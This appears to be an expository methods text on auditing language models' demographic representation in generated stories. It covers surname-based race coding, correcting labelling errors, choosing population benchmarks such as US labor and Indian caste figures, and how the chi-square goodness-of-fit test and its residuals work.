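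Inferring race from surnames also produces errors that mainly affect women. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, compared predicted with self-reported race for voters in six US states. A standard method that combines surname, first name and location correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference came from women who had taken the surname of a husband of another race. An audit that uses a surname table to infer characters' race would have the same problem when reporting results for a group such as Asian women.

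An auditor also cannot simply replace the table with a language model's judgement of which names are typical of a group. *ℓBISG* (2026) tested scores from name lists that language models produced, and found that the scores could not serve as probabilities of race because they do not account for how common each group is. The scores were much too low for White people, the largest group in the Florida data.

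An ordinary chi-square test does not apply to fractional counts, because its estimate of how much the counts should vary by chance assumes that each character falls wholly into one group. If a model always names all 100 of its characters Sarah, the estimated White share never varies from 74.9%, but the usual formula gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 4.3 percentage points. The expected counts are also wrong. Even for a perfectly representative set of characters, fractional counting pulls the estimates away from the census shares and toward the name table's averages, wherever the two differ. Shieh and colleagues calculated their p-values as if the fractions were whole counts. Each model's figure in each setting was based on at least 15,000 stories, so chance variation was tiny either way, and the choice of name table is the greater source of doubt.

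Resampling gives a better estimate of the chance variation in the fractional share. The auditor draws a new set of stories at random from the collected ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share. The auditor does this thousands of times. The right comparison for the share is the score that the benchmark population would get from the same table.

### Correcting for coding errors

Even when each character gets one whole label, some labels will be wrong, and the errors seldom cancel out. Two rates describe these errors. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of a group's true members that the coding identifies. Specificity is the share of everyone else that the coding keeps out of the group.

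Suppose 100 of 1,000 characters belong to a group, so its true share is 10%. Coding with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% correctly places 80 of them in the group, but also places 45 of the other 900 there. The observed count is 125, or 12.5%, and more than a third of those labels are wrong. If the group's population share is also 10%, the model's output is representative, yet a test on the observed counts gives a p-value below 1%. Collecting more stories would lower the p-value further without correcting the coding error.

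Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave a correction for this problem in medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a poor guide to the share who are ill:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.10, which recovers the 10%.

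With these error rates, the coding overstates any group whose true share is below 20% and understates any group above it. A true share of 2% is measured as 6.5%, and a true share of 50% as 42.5%. The overstatement is largest for rare groups, because nearly everyone is outside the group and could be miscoded into it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when the true share is 0.1%, wrongly flagging one item in a thousand makes about half of the flagged items false positives.

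Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the same formula to labels made by language models. To estimate the two error rates, the auditor needs a calibration set, a random sample of outputs that people have also coded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar, and compared its labels with hand coding on 164 pairs. The model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The study calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole papers, since pairs from one paper resemble each other, and by varying the two error rates within their own uncertainty. An audit of stories could do the same with prompts in place of papers.

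That last step matters because uncertainty about the error rates can outweigh all other sources of uncertainty. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the formula with prediction-powered inference, which corrects the observed share without using the error rates. It subtracts the average difference between the program's labels and the human labels in the calibration set. A tuned version starts from the human-coded share and uses the program's labels only as far as they improve precision. The paper's variance formulas give the following results for the example above, with 1,000 stories coded only by the program and 200 more coded by both the program and people.

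| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program's labels, uncorrected | 12.5% | ±2.0 |
| The 200 human-coded stories alone | 10% | ±4.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 10% | ±5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | ±4.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 10% | ±3.3 |

The uncorrected figure looks the most precise, but it is the only one centred on the wrong value. In this example, the Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than using the 200 human-coded stories alone, so an auditor with a calibration set of this size would do better with the tuned method.

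The correction can also give an impossible result, such as −2.7% if the observed share were 3%. A result below zero means that the assumed error rates don't fit the data, according to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for animal-health surveys. The formula can't correct for missing labels, because it assumes that every item has one. It also assumes that the human codes are correct, but coders can disagree. When two of Pipal and colleagues' coders looked up the same academics' public profiles, they agreed on gender 97% of the time but on race only 87%, excluding people whose race they could not determine.

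Comparisons between models are riskier still, because error rates measured on one model's writing may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models mark two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology, one marker's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for the first model's answers and 1.38 for the second's, where random guessing would give 1.00. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the less accurate one look better, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Stories differ from exam answers, but error rates could vary between models there too, because a character's group may be stated plainly in one model's stories and only implied by a name in another's. An auditor who wants to rank two models by how well they represent a group therefore needs human-coded stories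 from both.

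## Choosing the population figures

Accurate group counts still need a real population to compare them with, and the choice of population can reverse the finding. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about software developers in the United States, in which 20% of the developers are Asian and 10% are Black. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the racial makeup of American workers, both overall and by occupation. With its figures for 2023, the comparison looks like this:

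| Group | Stories | All workers | Gap, in points | Software developers | Gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 20% | 7% | +13 | 36.2% | −16.2 |
| Black | 10% | 13% | −3 | 6.5% | +3.5 |

The model writes about too many Asian developers and too few Black ones compared with the shares of each group among all workers, but the reverse is true compared with their shares among real developers. Both calculations are correct, but only the comparison with real developers tests whether the model portrays the profession accurately. The comparison with all workers would show a large Asian surplus even if the model matched the profession exactly.

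### Share of whom?

The choice of region can also change the sign of a gap. Scheduled Tribes accounted for 16% of GPT-4 Turbo's baseline death stories set in Odisha. They are 22% of that state's population but about 9% of India's, so their share of the stories is six points below the state figure and seven points above the national one. The prompt named Odisha, so the state figure is the right benchmark. If a prompt says only "India", the national figure is the natural choice, and if it names no country, there is no obvious benchmark.

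The right population also depends on the event in the story. Seth and colleagues compared stories about births, weddings and deaths with the same figures for each state's residents. Strictly, the babies in birth stories should resemble the babies born in the state, and groups with larger families have a larger share of births than of residents. Most people who die are old, so their mix of groups reflects an earlier generation. These differences are probably small compared with the excess of 23 to 64 percentage points for General Castes. The marriage figures have the same problem, because they came from a survey of couples who were already married, some for decades, whereas the stories described new weddings. For invented patients, the relevant population is usually people with the disease, and the auditor must decide whether that means everyone who has it, everyone with a diagnosis, or only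 new cases.

It is often hard to match a job title to an official occupation category. A model asked for a biologist may describe someone who studies tumours in a hospital laboratory. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has one category for biological scientists, who are 9.8% Asian, and another for medical scientists, who are 41.1% Asian. Among cooks, 39.6% are Hispanic, compared with 20.7% of chefs and head cooks. An auditor can guard against a poor match by reading a sample of the outputs to see which category fits the characters' work, and by checking whether the finding holds under the next most plausible category.

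The benchmark should match the coded characters in place, period, age range and categories, and its shares should add up to 100%. Age is easy to overlook. Shieh and colleagues use a census figure of 59.3% White, which covers Americans of all ages, but 15 of their 50 scenarios are about school pupils. American children are less likely than adults to be White, so an all-ages benchmark makes a surplus of White pupils look smaller than it is. Labor statistics, by contrast, leave out children under 16.

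Even a regular official series can be compiled differently from one year to the next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated its 2025 averages from 11 months because a government shutdown stopped data collection in October. It also adopted a newer classification of industries that year, and warns that the 2025 figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. An auditor who compares each new model with the latest year's data could mistake a change in the statistics for a change in the models.

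### When one person belongs to two groups

American labor statistics don't meet the requirement that shares add up to 100%, because they record Hispanic origin separately from race. A Hispanic worker also appears under White, Black, Asian or another race. Suppose that of 100 workers, 60 are White and not Hispanic, 18 are both White and Hispanic, 12 are Black and 10 are Asian. An official table would count the 18 twice and show 78% White and 18% Hispanic. If a model generated 100 personas that matched these workers exactly, but gave each persona a single label and used "Hispanic" for the 18, only 60% would be labeled White, 18 percentage points below the official figure.

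| Group | Official table | Model's labels | Apparent gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 78 | 60 | −18 |
| Hispanic | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Black | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Asian | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 118 | 100 | −18 |

The model has left nobody out, so the White deficit of 18 points is not a real shortage. An auditor who looked for personas with two labels would also find none, although the official table implies 18, and might wrongly report a shortage of "multi-race" people. If the model labelled the 18 as White instead, the White gap would disappear and the Hispanic gap would be −18 points.

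Rescaling the official shares to add up to 100% doesn't solve the problem. Dividing each by 1.18 gives 66.1% White, 15.3% Hispanic, 10.2% Black and 8.5% Asian. The perfectly representative model now seems to have six points too few White workers and slightly too many from each other group. With 1,000 personas, a chi-square test would reject the hypothesis that the model matches these shares, with a p-value below 0.001.

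The problem affects a large audit, *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). They had four models generate worker profiles with an ethnicity field for 41 US occupations, and compared the results with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2023. On average, White workers were 31 percentage points below their official share and Black workers 9 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers 12 points above. The models could assign several labels to a profile, but did so for fewer than 1% of profiles.

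These four gaps are enough to estimate how much of the White deficit comes from the overlap. If nearly every persona has one label from among the four groups, the models' shares add up to about 100%. The gaps add up to

−31 − 9 + 17 + 12 = −11,

so the official shares must have added up to about 111%. White, Black and Asian people make up about 97% of all employed Americans. If the same is true in these occupations, the Hispanic share averaged about 14%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 89% of Hispanic people in the labor force are White, and 89% of 14% is about 12%. Roughly 12 of the 31 points are therefore an effect of the double counting. That leaves a White deficit of about 19 points. The estimate is rough, because the published gaps are rounded and the 89% may not hold in every occupation, but the overlap seems to explain somewhat more than a third of the reported deficit.

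The Hispanic share varies widely between jobs. Only 5.4% of biological scientists are Hispanic, so the overlap between the Hispanic and White categories can explain only about five points of the −84-point White gap for biologists in Mistral-medium's profiles. The model made almost none of its biologists White and about 97% of them Asian. Using a different job category for comparison would not explain this result, because even among medical scientists the Asian share is only 41.1%.

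By contrast, official figures put maids and housekeeping cleaners at 74.0% White and 51.9% Hispanic. If 89% of the Hispanic workers are White, they account for 46 of the 74 points, and only about 28% of the workforce is White and not Hispanic. A model that made every housekeeper Hispanic would have an apparent White gap of −74 points, nearly two-thirds of it from double counting. Double counting can't explain the Hispanic surplus of about 48 points that van der Linden and colleagues found for housekeepers, or the average Hispanic surplus of 17 points, because the official Hispanic share includes everyone the label covers.

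Van der Linden and colleagues discuss the overlap in an appendix on mixed-race representation. They estimate it by adding the four official shares and subtracting 100, and find that the models' rate of multiple labels is 10 to 40 points lower. They correctly attribute most of this difference to Hispanic people who also report a race, not to a lack of characters who are, for example, both Black and White. But they don't adjust their White gaps accordingly. Their formula also tends to understate the overlap. If the White, Black, Asian and other races together make up 100%, then adding the Hispanic share and leaving out the other races gives a total of

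100 + Hispanic share − share of other races.

Adding the White, Black, Asian and Hispanic percentages and subtracting 100 gives the Hispanic share minus the share of other races. For biological scientists, the result is 2.9 percentage points, which is less than the roughly 5% who are counted twice because they are Hispanic and also White, Black or Asian.

The cleanest way to avoid counting Hispanic people twice is to use a benchmark with separate categories such as "Hispanic, of any race" and "White, not Hispanic", which many census tables provide. If the only available table double-counts them, the auditor can record race and Hispanic origin separately and run two tests, one for race and one for Hispanic origin. This requires knowing both for each character, and a Hispanic surname in a story may not indicate the character's race.

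### Where the Indian caste shares came from

Seth and colleagues cite India's 2011 census for their population figures. The census has suitable figures for religion but only partial figures for caste, because it recorded whether people belonged to a Scheduled Caste or a Scheduled Tribe and grouped everyone else together. The separate Socio Economic and Caste Census, which began the same year, asked about every caste, but the government never published the caste totals.

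The paper's reference list includes Pew Research Center's report on measuring caste. Its national shares match those in Pew's survey, including 25% for Scheduled Castes and 9% for Scheduled Tribes. The official 2011 figures are 16.6% and 8.6%. The paper also puts the three groups together at 64% of the population, although its separate figures add up to 69%.

Part of the eight-point difference for Scheduled Castes may come from the definition. Pew asked people which category they belonged to, but the law restricts Scheduled Caste status to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, so a Christian from a Dalit family may claim the label in a survey but not in a census. If a model made 17% of its characters Scheduled Caste in stories set simply in India, it would match the official count and fall eight points short of Pew's figure. The official count suits Seth and colleagues' coding better, because they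 used government lists to assign castes to categories.

The tests used separate population shares for each state, not the national figures. The state shares for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes closely match the census. For Rajasthan, for example, the paper uses 18% and 13%, while the census figures are 17.8% and 13.5%. The state shares for Other Backward Classes must come from another source, probably a household survey, but the paper does not identify it. An error in these shares would also distort the General Caste share, which is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

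The main finding would hold even if the population figures were off by ten points. Rajasthan's benchmark is 42% Other Backward Classes and 27% General Castes. If the true figure for Other Backward Classes were 52%, General Castes would be 17%, and if it were 32%, they would be 37%. General Castes made up 70% of the baseline birth stories, far above either figure. The findings about the requests for variety are more sensitive to such an error. Asking for "another story" lowered the General Caste share of those stories to 16%, an apparent overcorrection of 11 points. If the true share were 17%, that result would be almost exactly right, and the result for "a different story", which seemed to match the state's population, would be ten points too high.

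Better figures should come from India's next census, which the government postponed from 2021 because of the pandemic. In April 2025 it decided to include a full caste count, the first since 1931. It plans to list houses between April and September 2026 and to hold the main count of people, including the caste question, in February 2027. Until the results appear, any caste benchmark that separates Other Backward Classes from General Castes must rely on surveys or state governments' counts.

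Age alone is a minor concern with the 2011 figures, although they were more than a decade old when the researchers collected their stories. Between the 2001 and 2011 censuses, the national share of Scheduled Castes rose from 16.2% to 16.6%, and that of Scheduled Tribes from 8.2% to 8.6%. A similar change after 2011 would hardly alter gaps of 30 points or more. An old benchmark is riskier for a population that changes quickly, such as the workforce of a growing industry or a city with heavy migration.

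### People the census misses

A recent census can also be wrong. After the 2020 US census, officials surveyed a separate sample of people and matched their records to the census to see whom it had missed or counted twice. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) reports the results:

| Group | Error in the census count |
| --- | --- |
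| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −5.64% |
| Hispanic | −4.99% |
| Black | −3.30% |
| White, not Hispanic | +1.64% |
| Asian | +2.62% |

The total was off by only 0.24%, which could be due to chance, because the errors for different groups largely cancelled out. An accurate total therefore doesn't guarantee accurate shares. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) also reports that the disparities grew over the decade. The Hispanic undercount, for instance, was 1.54% in 2010.

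These percentages describe the error in each group's count, and the effect on its share of the population is much smaller. Hispanic people made up 18.7 of every 100 people counted in 2020. If the census missed 4.99% of them, the corrected figure is 18.7 divided by 0.9501, or 19.7. The corrected total for the whole population is 100.24, so their true share was about 19.6%. The benchmark is therefore too low by almost one percentage point, which makes a model's shortfall of Hispanic characters look slightly smaller than it is. An error of this size can create or hide a one-point gap but is too small to explain a gap of 20 points.

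A state's total can be further off without harming its benchmark, because the groups' shares go wrong only when the census misses a larger proportion of some groups than of others. The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) found no significant error in 36 states. Among the other 14, Tennessee had an undercount of 4.78% and Hawaii an overcount of 6.79%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census*.

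Correcting a benchmark for undercount adds uncertainty, because estimates of the undercount differ. The Census Bureau's estimate from birth, death and other records implies that the 2020 census missed 5.4% of children under five, while the estimate from the follow-up survey was 2.79%. For young adults, one method showed an overcount and the other an undercount, perhaps because the survey excluded college dormitories. A sensible approach is to use the official shares unadjusted and check whether the conclusion changes when they are shifted by one or two percentage points.

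### Groups that are merged or missing

An audit cannot find a gap for a group that has no figure in the benchmark. Van der Linden and colleagues compared only men and women and four racial and ethnic groups because the labor statistics by occupation cover no others. They could not test the models' shares of non-binary workers, or of Black women as a separate group. The statistics also omit racial figures for small occupations, including economists, actuaries and mathematicians.

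Merging groups can hide a distortion completely. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Asian people in the US labor force in 2023 were 26% Indian, 21% Chinese, 15% Filipino, 10% Vietnamese, 7% Korean and 4% Japanese. A model that made 7% of its workers Asian would match the national figure even if all of them were Japanese. Middle Eastern and North African people have traditionally been counted as White in US statistics, so a model that never wrote about them could still have the right White share.

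US race and ethnicity categories are changing. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets them for federal agencies, combined the questions on race and Hispanic origin into one and gave Middle Eastern and North African people a category of their own. The government first gave agencies until March 2029 to adopt the change, then extended the deadline by six months. In late 2025 officials said they were reviewing the revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tables for 2025 still treat Hispanic origin separately from race.

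Groups would still overlap under the new combined question, because people may choose more than one answer. But the question could change the benchmark even if the population stayed the same. Someone now counted as both White and Hispanic might choose only "Hispanic" on the combined form, which would lower the official White share. Auditors who compare results from before and after the change will need to convert both years to the same categories.

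The name tables that auditors use for coding can also misrepresent the population. Shieh and colleagues considered a table built from mortgage applications before choosing Florida's voter records. People in the mortgage data were 82.33% White and 4.20% Black, compared with census shares of 59.30% and about 13.5%. Fractional counts from that table would have pulled every model's estimated White share towards 82%.

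### Benchmarks that are themselves samples

A goodness-of-fit test treats the benchmark as exact. That is reasonable for most census shares, despite the undercount, because a census tries to count everyone. Workforce figures usually come from sample surveys, which are subject to chance variation. For one small area in 2024, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Sex by Occupation for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2026) estimates 1,706 (±849) physicians and surgeons and 497 (±582) people in a group of nurses outside the main nursing category. Shares calculated from such numbers are too uncertain to serve as a benchmark.

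National figures for a small occupation can be unreliable too. The labor statistics by race come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, and about 161 million Americans had jobs in 2023. If each household had one worker, the survey would include only about 44 of the country's 118,000 biological scientists each month. Households remain in the sample for several months, so the yearly figure might be based on 150 different scientists. A White share of 85% estimated from 150 people has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

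The survey may find nobody in the rarest combinations of group and occupation. The 2023 table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the Asian share of judges, magistrates and other judicial workers as 0.0%, and the Black share of materials engineers as 0.0% too. Both groups have members, but the survey found too few to register. If an auditor took the first figure literally, the expected number of Asian judges would be zero and the chi-square statistic would be undefined. Merging the small groups or averaging several years of data avoids this.

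When the benchmark's margin of error is close to or larger than that of the output shares, a two-sample test should replace the goodness-of-fit test. This test checks whether two samples could plausibly have come from populations with the same shares, allowing for chance in both. For example, if 800 of 1,000 generated biologists are White (80%) and 136 of 160 biologists in a survey are White (85%), a goodness-of-fit test that treats the 85% as exact gives a p-value of about one in 100,000. A two-sample test first pools the data, which gives 936 White biologists out of 1,160 (80.7%), and then compares each sample with that pooled share. Its p-value is about 14%, so chance could easily produce the five-point gap.

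Van der Linden and colleagues collected 10,000 personas per occupation from three of their models, which reduces the margin of error for an 85% share to less than one percentage point. Almost all the remaining chance error in such a comparison comes from the survey, so generating more personas would barely reduce it.

Real surveys weight their respondents and often interview several people in one household, so their raw counts do not behave like independent draws. It is better to use the standard error that the statistics agency publishes. For a single group, the auditor divides the gap by

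√(standard error of the output share² + standard error of the benchmark share²).

A result above about 2 or below about −2 corresponds to a p-value below 5%. The benchmark's uncertainty is safe to ignore when its standard error is much smaller than the output's. By the same formula, the combined standard error is only about 5% larger than the output's alone if the benchmark's standard error is a third of the output's, but 41% larger if the two are equal.

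A two-sample test is also the right choice when there is no official benchmark and the auditor compares one collection of texts with another. The second collection might be stories by human authors, outputs from another model, or the same model's answers to a different prompt. For example, testing whether asking for "another story" changed GPT-4 Turbo's caste mix means comparing two samples of 100 stories. The usual test would need an adjustment in this case because each new story could depend on the earlier ones.

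## How the chi-square goodness-of-fit test works

A model that matched the population perfectly would still produce a slightly different mix of groups in each batch of 100 stories. After an auditor codes the stories and chooses the population shares, the chi-square goodness-of-fit test measures how far the batch's mix is from those shares and how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

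### The null hypothesis

The test starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption the auditor makes provisionally to see whether the data contradict it. For n outputs, k groups, and benchmark shares p₁ to pₖ that add up to 1, the null hypothesis is that each output falls into group i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The group counts then follow a multinomial distribution, as would the counts of each face in n rolls of a k-sided die whose faces can have unequal probabilities.

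The expected count for group i is n × pᵢ, the group's average count over many batches. If the population shares are 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, the expected counts for 100 stories are 60, 20, 15 and 5. Those exact counts are the most likely single result, but they occur only about 0.2% of the time. Since every particular result is improbable, the auditor can't reject the null hypothesis just because the observed counts were unlikely. The auditor needs to measure how far the observed counts are from the expected counts and calculate a p-value for that distance.

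### Building the statistic

The English statistician Karl Pearson (1900), in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*, supplied both. He objected to scientists who judged by eye whether data fitted a theory. The astronomer George Airy had printed a table of observational errors as evident confirmation of the bell-shaped normal curve, and Pearson calculated that errors which really followed the curve would fit it that badly only about once in 71 tries. His measure of distance, with O for an observed count and E for an expected one, is

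X² = the sum over all groups of (O − E)² / E.

Without the squares, the surpluses and shortfalls would cancel out, because both sets of counts add up to n. Dividing by E puts large and small groups on a common scale. *Categorical Data*, a set of lecture notes from the College of Staten Island, points out that an error of 5 is much more informative when the expected count is 10 than when it is 100. Chance errors grow roughly with the square root of the expected count. If each group is a small part of the sample, a count expected to be 100 is typically off by about 10, and a count expected to be 4 is off by about 2. Both errors add about 1 to the statistic.

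Dividing by E works, even though the exact variance of a count is E(1 − p), because the counts must add up to a fixed total. In the earlier example of 500 stories about doctors, 300 of the doctors were women, where the benchmark predicted 200. The women's term is 100²/200 = 50 and the men's is 100²/300 = 33.3, for a total of 83.3. The women's count has a standard error of √(500 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 10.95, so it is 9.13 standard errors too high. Squaring 9.13 also gives 83.3, so the two terms together equal the squared error in the women's count, measured in standard errors.

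A test with two groups has one degree of freedom, and a test with k groups has k − 1. Pearson explained that the errors, the differences between observed and expected counts, add up to zero, so the last one is fixed once the others are known. The average size of the statistic is also k − 1 under the null hypothesis, because the term for a group with population share p averages 1 − p. For shares of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, the averages are 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95, which add up to 3.

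To turn the statistic into a p-value, the auditor must know how it varies by chance. Each count is a sum of many independent yes-or-no outcomes, so by the central limit theorem it approximately follows a normal curve when n is large. The chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom describes the sum of the squares of k − 1 independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A change of coordinates converts the k dependent errors in the counts into k − 1 independent variables.

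Pearson derived the test geometrically. Sets of counts that are about equally probable lie on an ellipsoid around the expected counts. He transformed the ellipsoid into a sphere with squared radius X², and the p-value is the probability of a set of counts falling on or outside that sphere. *Seven proofs of the Pearson Chi-squared independence test and its graphical interpretation* (Benhamou and Melot, 2018) collects other derivations. The chi-square approximation is poor for small samples, so textbooks usually recommend counts of at least 5, though Penn State's course text *Binomial and Multinomial Inference* says this is not a strict rule.

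### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about a country with four groups, and 81 are about group A, 8 about B, 10 about C and 1 about D.

| Group | Expected | Observed | O − E | (O − E)² / E | Adjusted residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 81 | +21 | 7.35 | 4.29 |
| B | 20 | 8 | −12 | 7.20 | −3.00 |
| C | 15 | 10 | −5 | 1.67 | −1.40 |
| D | 5 | 1 | −4 | 3.20 | −1.84 |
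| Total | 100 | 100 | 0 | 19.42 | |

With 3 degrees of freedom, the statistic exceeds 7.81 by chance in 5% of batches. It reaches 19.42 in only about 0.02% of them, so the p-value is about 0.0002 and the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

This result applies to the four groups jointly and does not identify which of them differ from the benchmark. Suppose a second model wrote 61, 16, 9 and 14 stories about the same groups. Its terms are 0.02, 0.80, 2.40 and 16.20, which also add up to 19.42, so it has the same p-value. But the first model writes far too many stories about group A and too few about the others, while the second writes almost exactly the expected number about group A and nearly three times the expected number about group D.

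### Finding the groups that differ

Many researchers stop at the overall result. Sharpe (2015), in *Your Chi-Square Test is Statistically Significant*, looked at 13 psychology articles that reported 121 chi-square tests. Of these, 34 had more than one degree of freedom, and for almost all of those the researchers did nothing further to find the source of the result.

The last column of the table gives the simplest follow-up, the adjusted residual. It is a group's error divided by its standard error:

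(O − E) / √(E(1 − p)).

For group A, the adjusted residual is 21 / √(60 × 0.4) = 4.29. When the null hypothesis is true and the expected count is large enough, an adjusted residual falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. Its square is the chi-square statistic for a test of that group against all the others combined, as in the example of the doctors.

The individual terms of the overall statistic don't reliably show which group has the stronger evidence of a gap. Groups A and B have almost equal terms, 7.35 and 7.20, but the evidence is stronger for A. Because group A has 60% of the population, its count varies less by chance than √60 would suggest, and its term doesn't allow for this. The same problem affects the Pearson residual, (O − E)/√E, which is only 2.71 for group A. In a support note on two-way tables, IBM warns that these unadjusted residuals understate a poor fit. The names are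 easy to confuse because IBM's SPSS labels the unadjusted version "standardized", a word that some textbooks use for the adjusted one. The statistics program R calls the adjusted version "stdres", according to the R Project's *Pearson's Chi-squared Test for Count Data*.

With four groups checked at ±1.96, at least one residual could fall outside the limits in up to 20% of batches, even for a perfectly representative model. One remedy that Sharpe describes, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With four groups, each is tested at 1.25%, and the limits widen to ±2.50. The residuals for groups A and B still fall outside them.

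Group D's residual is not significant, even at ±1.96, although the group appears in only one story where five were expected. A residual measures the strength of the evidence, which is limited when only five stories are expected. If group D had been missing altogether, its residual would have been −2.29, still inside the corrected limits. The Scheduled Tribes in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh are a more extreme case. They make up 1% of the population, so a set of 100 stories with none about them gives a residual of about −1. Seth and colleagues report that the shortfall for these tribes in the baseline birth stories was not significant in either state, but no shortfall could have been significant with only 100 stories.

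Seth and colleagues attach significance stars to each group's gap in their charts, but their methods section describes only the overall test. That test gives one p-value for a whole set of stories, so stars that differ between groups in the same set must come from another calculation. For example, in the death stories for Tamil Nadu, they report p < 0.01 for the General Castes, who made up 28% of the stories and 5% of the population. The adjusted residual for 28 stories out of 100 would be 10.6, with a p-value far below their strictest threshold of 0.001.

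They also argue that they needed no Bonferroni correction because they compared each set of stories with the census only once. That is true of the overall test within one set, but not of the four separate tests on the four groups. The excess of General Castes in the baseline stories would survive any reasonable correction, since its smallest adjusted residual, for Odisha's death stories, is 6.7, but the significance stars on the smaller gaps are less secure.

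### Tests that are easy to confuse with this one

Two other Pearson chi-square tests use the same sum of (O − E)²/E. A test of independence checks whether two characteristics in one sample are related, such as a character's caste and whether the character is rich. A test of homogeneity compares two or more samples, such as the stories of two models. An auditor needs a two-sample test when the benchmark is itself a survey, and usually uses the test of homogeneity.

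The chi-square tests of independence and homogeneity don't use outside population shares. Their expected counts come from the table's own totals, as row total × column total / grand total, and estimating them from the data reduces the degrees of freedom to (rows − 1) × (columns − 1). If two models each gave group A 81 of 100 stories and matched on the other groups too, the chi-square statistic for homogeneity would be 0, even though both models were 21 percentage points above group A's population share of 60%.

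The three tests are easy to mix up in software. In R, one function, chisq.test, runs all of them, and the shape of the data determines which one it runs. If the auditor enters the four observed counts and the four benchmark shares, the function returns a statistic of 19.42. If the auditor instead enters the observed and expected counts as the two rows of a table, R treats the benchmark as a second sample of 100 stories. The statistic drops to 11.94 and the p-value rises to about 0.008. If the auditor enters the observed counts but leaves out the shares, R tests against equal shares for all four groups, and the statistic is 169.

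The G-test, by contrast, has the same null hypothesis and the same degrees of freedom as the goodness-of-fit test but measures distance differently, as

G = 2 × the sum over all groups of O × ln(O/E),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the worked example G is 22.63 and the p-value is about 0.00005. The two statistics are usually close when the expected counts are large. In an audit, the main difference is in how they treat a group with no stories at all. Its term in Pearson's statistic equals its expected count, so an absent group that should have had 20 stories adds 20 to the total. In the G-test its term is zero. The overall G-test still registers the absence, because the missing stories have gone to other groups, but Penn State cautions against reading the zero as a sign that the model fits that group well.

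### What a rejection leaves open

The test can reject even when the mismatch is small, as the earlier example of 50,000 stories about doctors showed. Pearson's first example, which used 26,306 throws of twelve dice by the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, also showed this. Pearson compared the number of fives and sixes in each throw with what fair dice would give. The statistic was 43.87 with 12 degrees of freedom, for a p-value of 0.000016, but fives and sixes made up 33.77% of the results, against 33.33% for fair dice.

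The null hypothesis also combines several assumptions, and a rejection does not show which of them is false. An exercise in the Penn State lesson *Chi-Square Goodness-of-Fit Tests* tests whether a sample of students is "(random and) representative" of a student body that is 60% female. A large statistic could mean that the sample was not random or that the 60% was wrong. In an audit, it could mean that the model favours a group, but also that the outputs are correlated, the coding is biased or the benchmark describes the wrong population. Correlation alone can produce a large statistic. If a model wrote every story twice, the statistic for a perfectly representative set would average 6 instead of 3.

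Pearson had the same problem with the roulette tables at Monte Carlo. For the runs of one colour in July 1892, he found a statistic of 172.43 and a p-value of about 14.5 in 10³⁰. He concluded that chance had very little to do with the results, but the p-value could not show whether the wheel or the record of its spins was faulty.

Rejecting the null hypothesis also does not show what caused the difference or whether it is harmful. The 81 stories about group A would give the same value of 19.42 whether the excess came from the model's training text or from a phrase in the prompt, and whether the stories flattered the group or mocked it.

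### Why a pass is not a match

Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that it is true. In a Penn State example, 30 rolls of a die include ten fours, twice the expected number. The statistic is 9.2 with 5 degrees of freedom and the p-value is 0.10, so the test doesn't reject the hypothesis that the die is fair. The course text concludes only that there isn't enough evidence to call the die unfair. Pearson likewise warned that a theory that fits a small sample well may fail in a larger one, since the statistic for the same percentage mismatch grows in proportion to the sample size. An auditor could therefore help a model pass by collecting very few stories.

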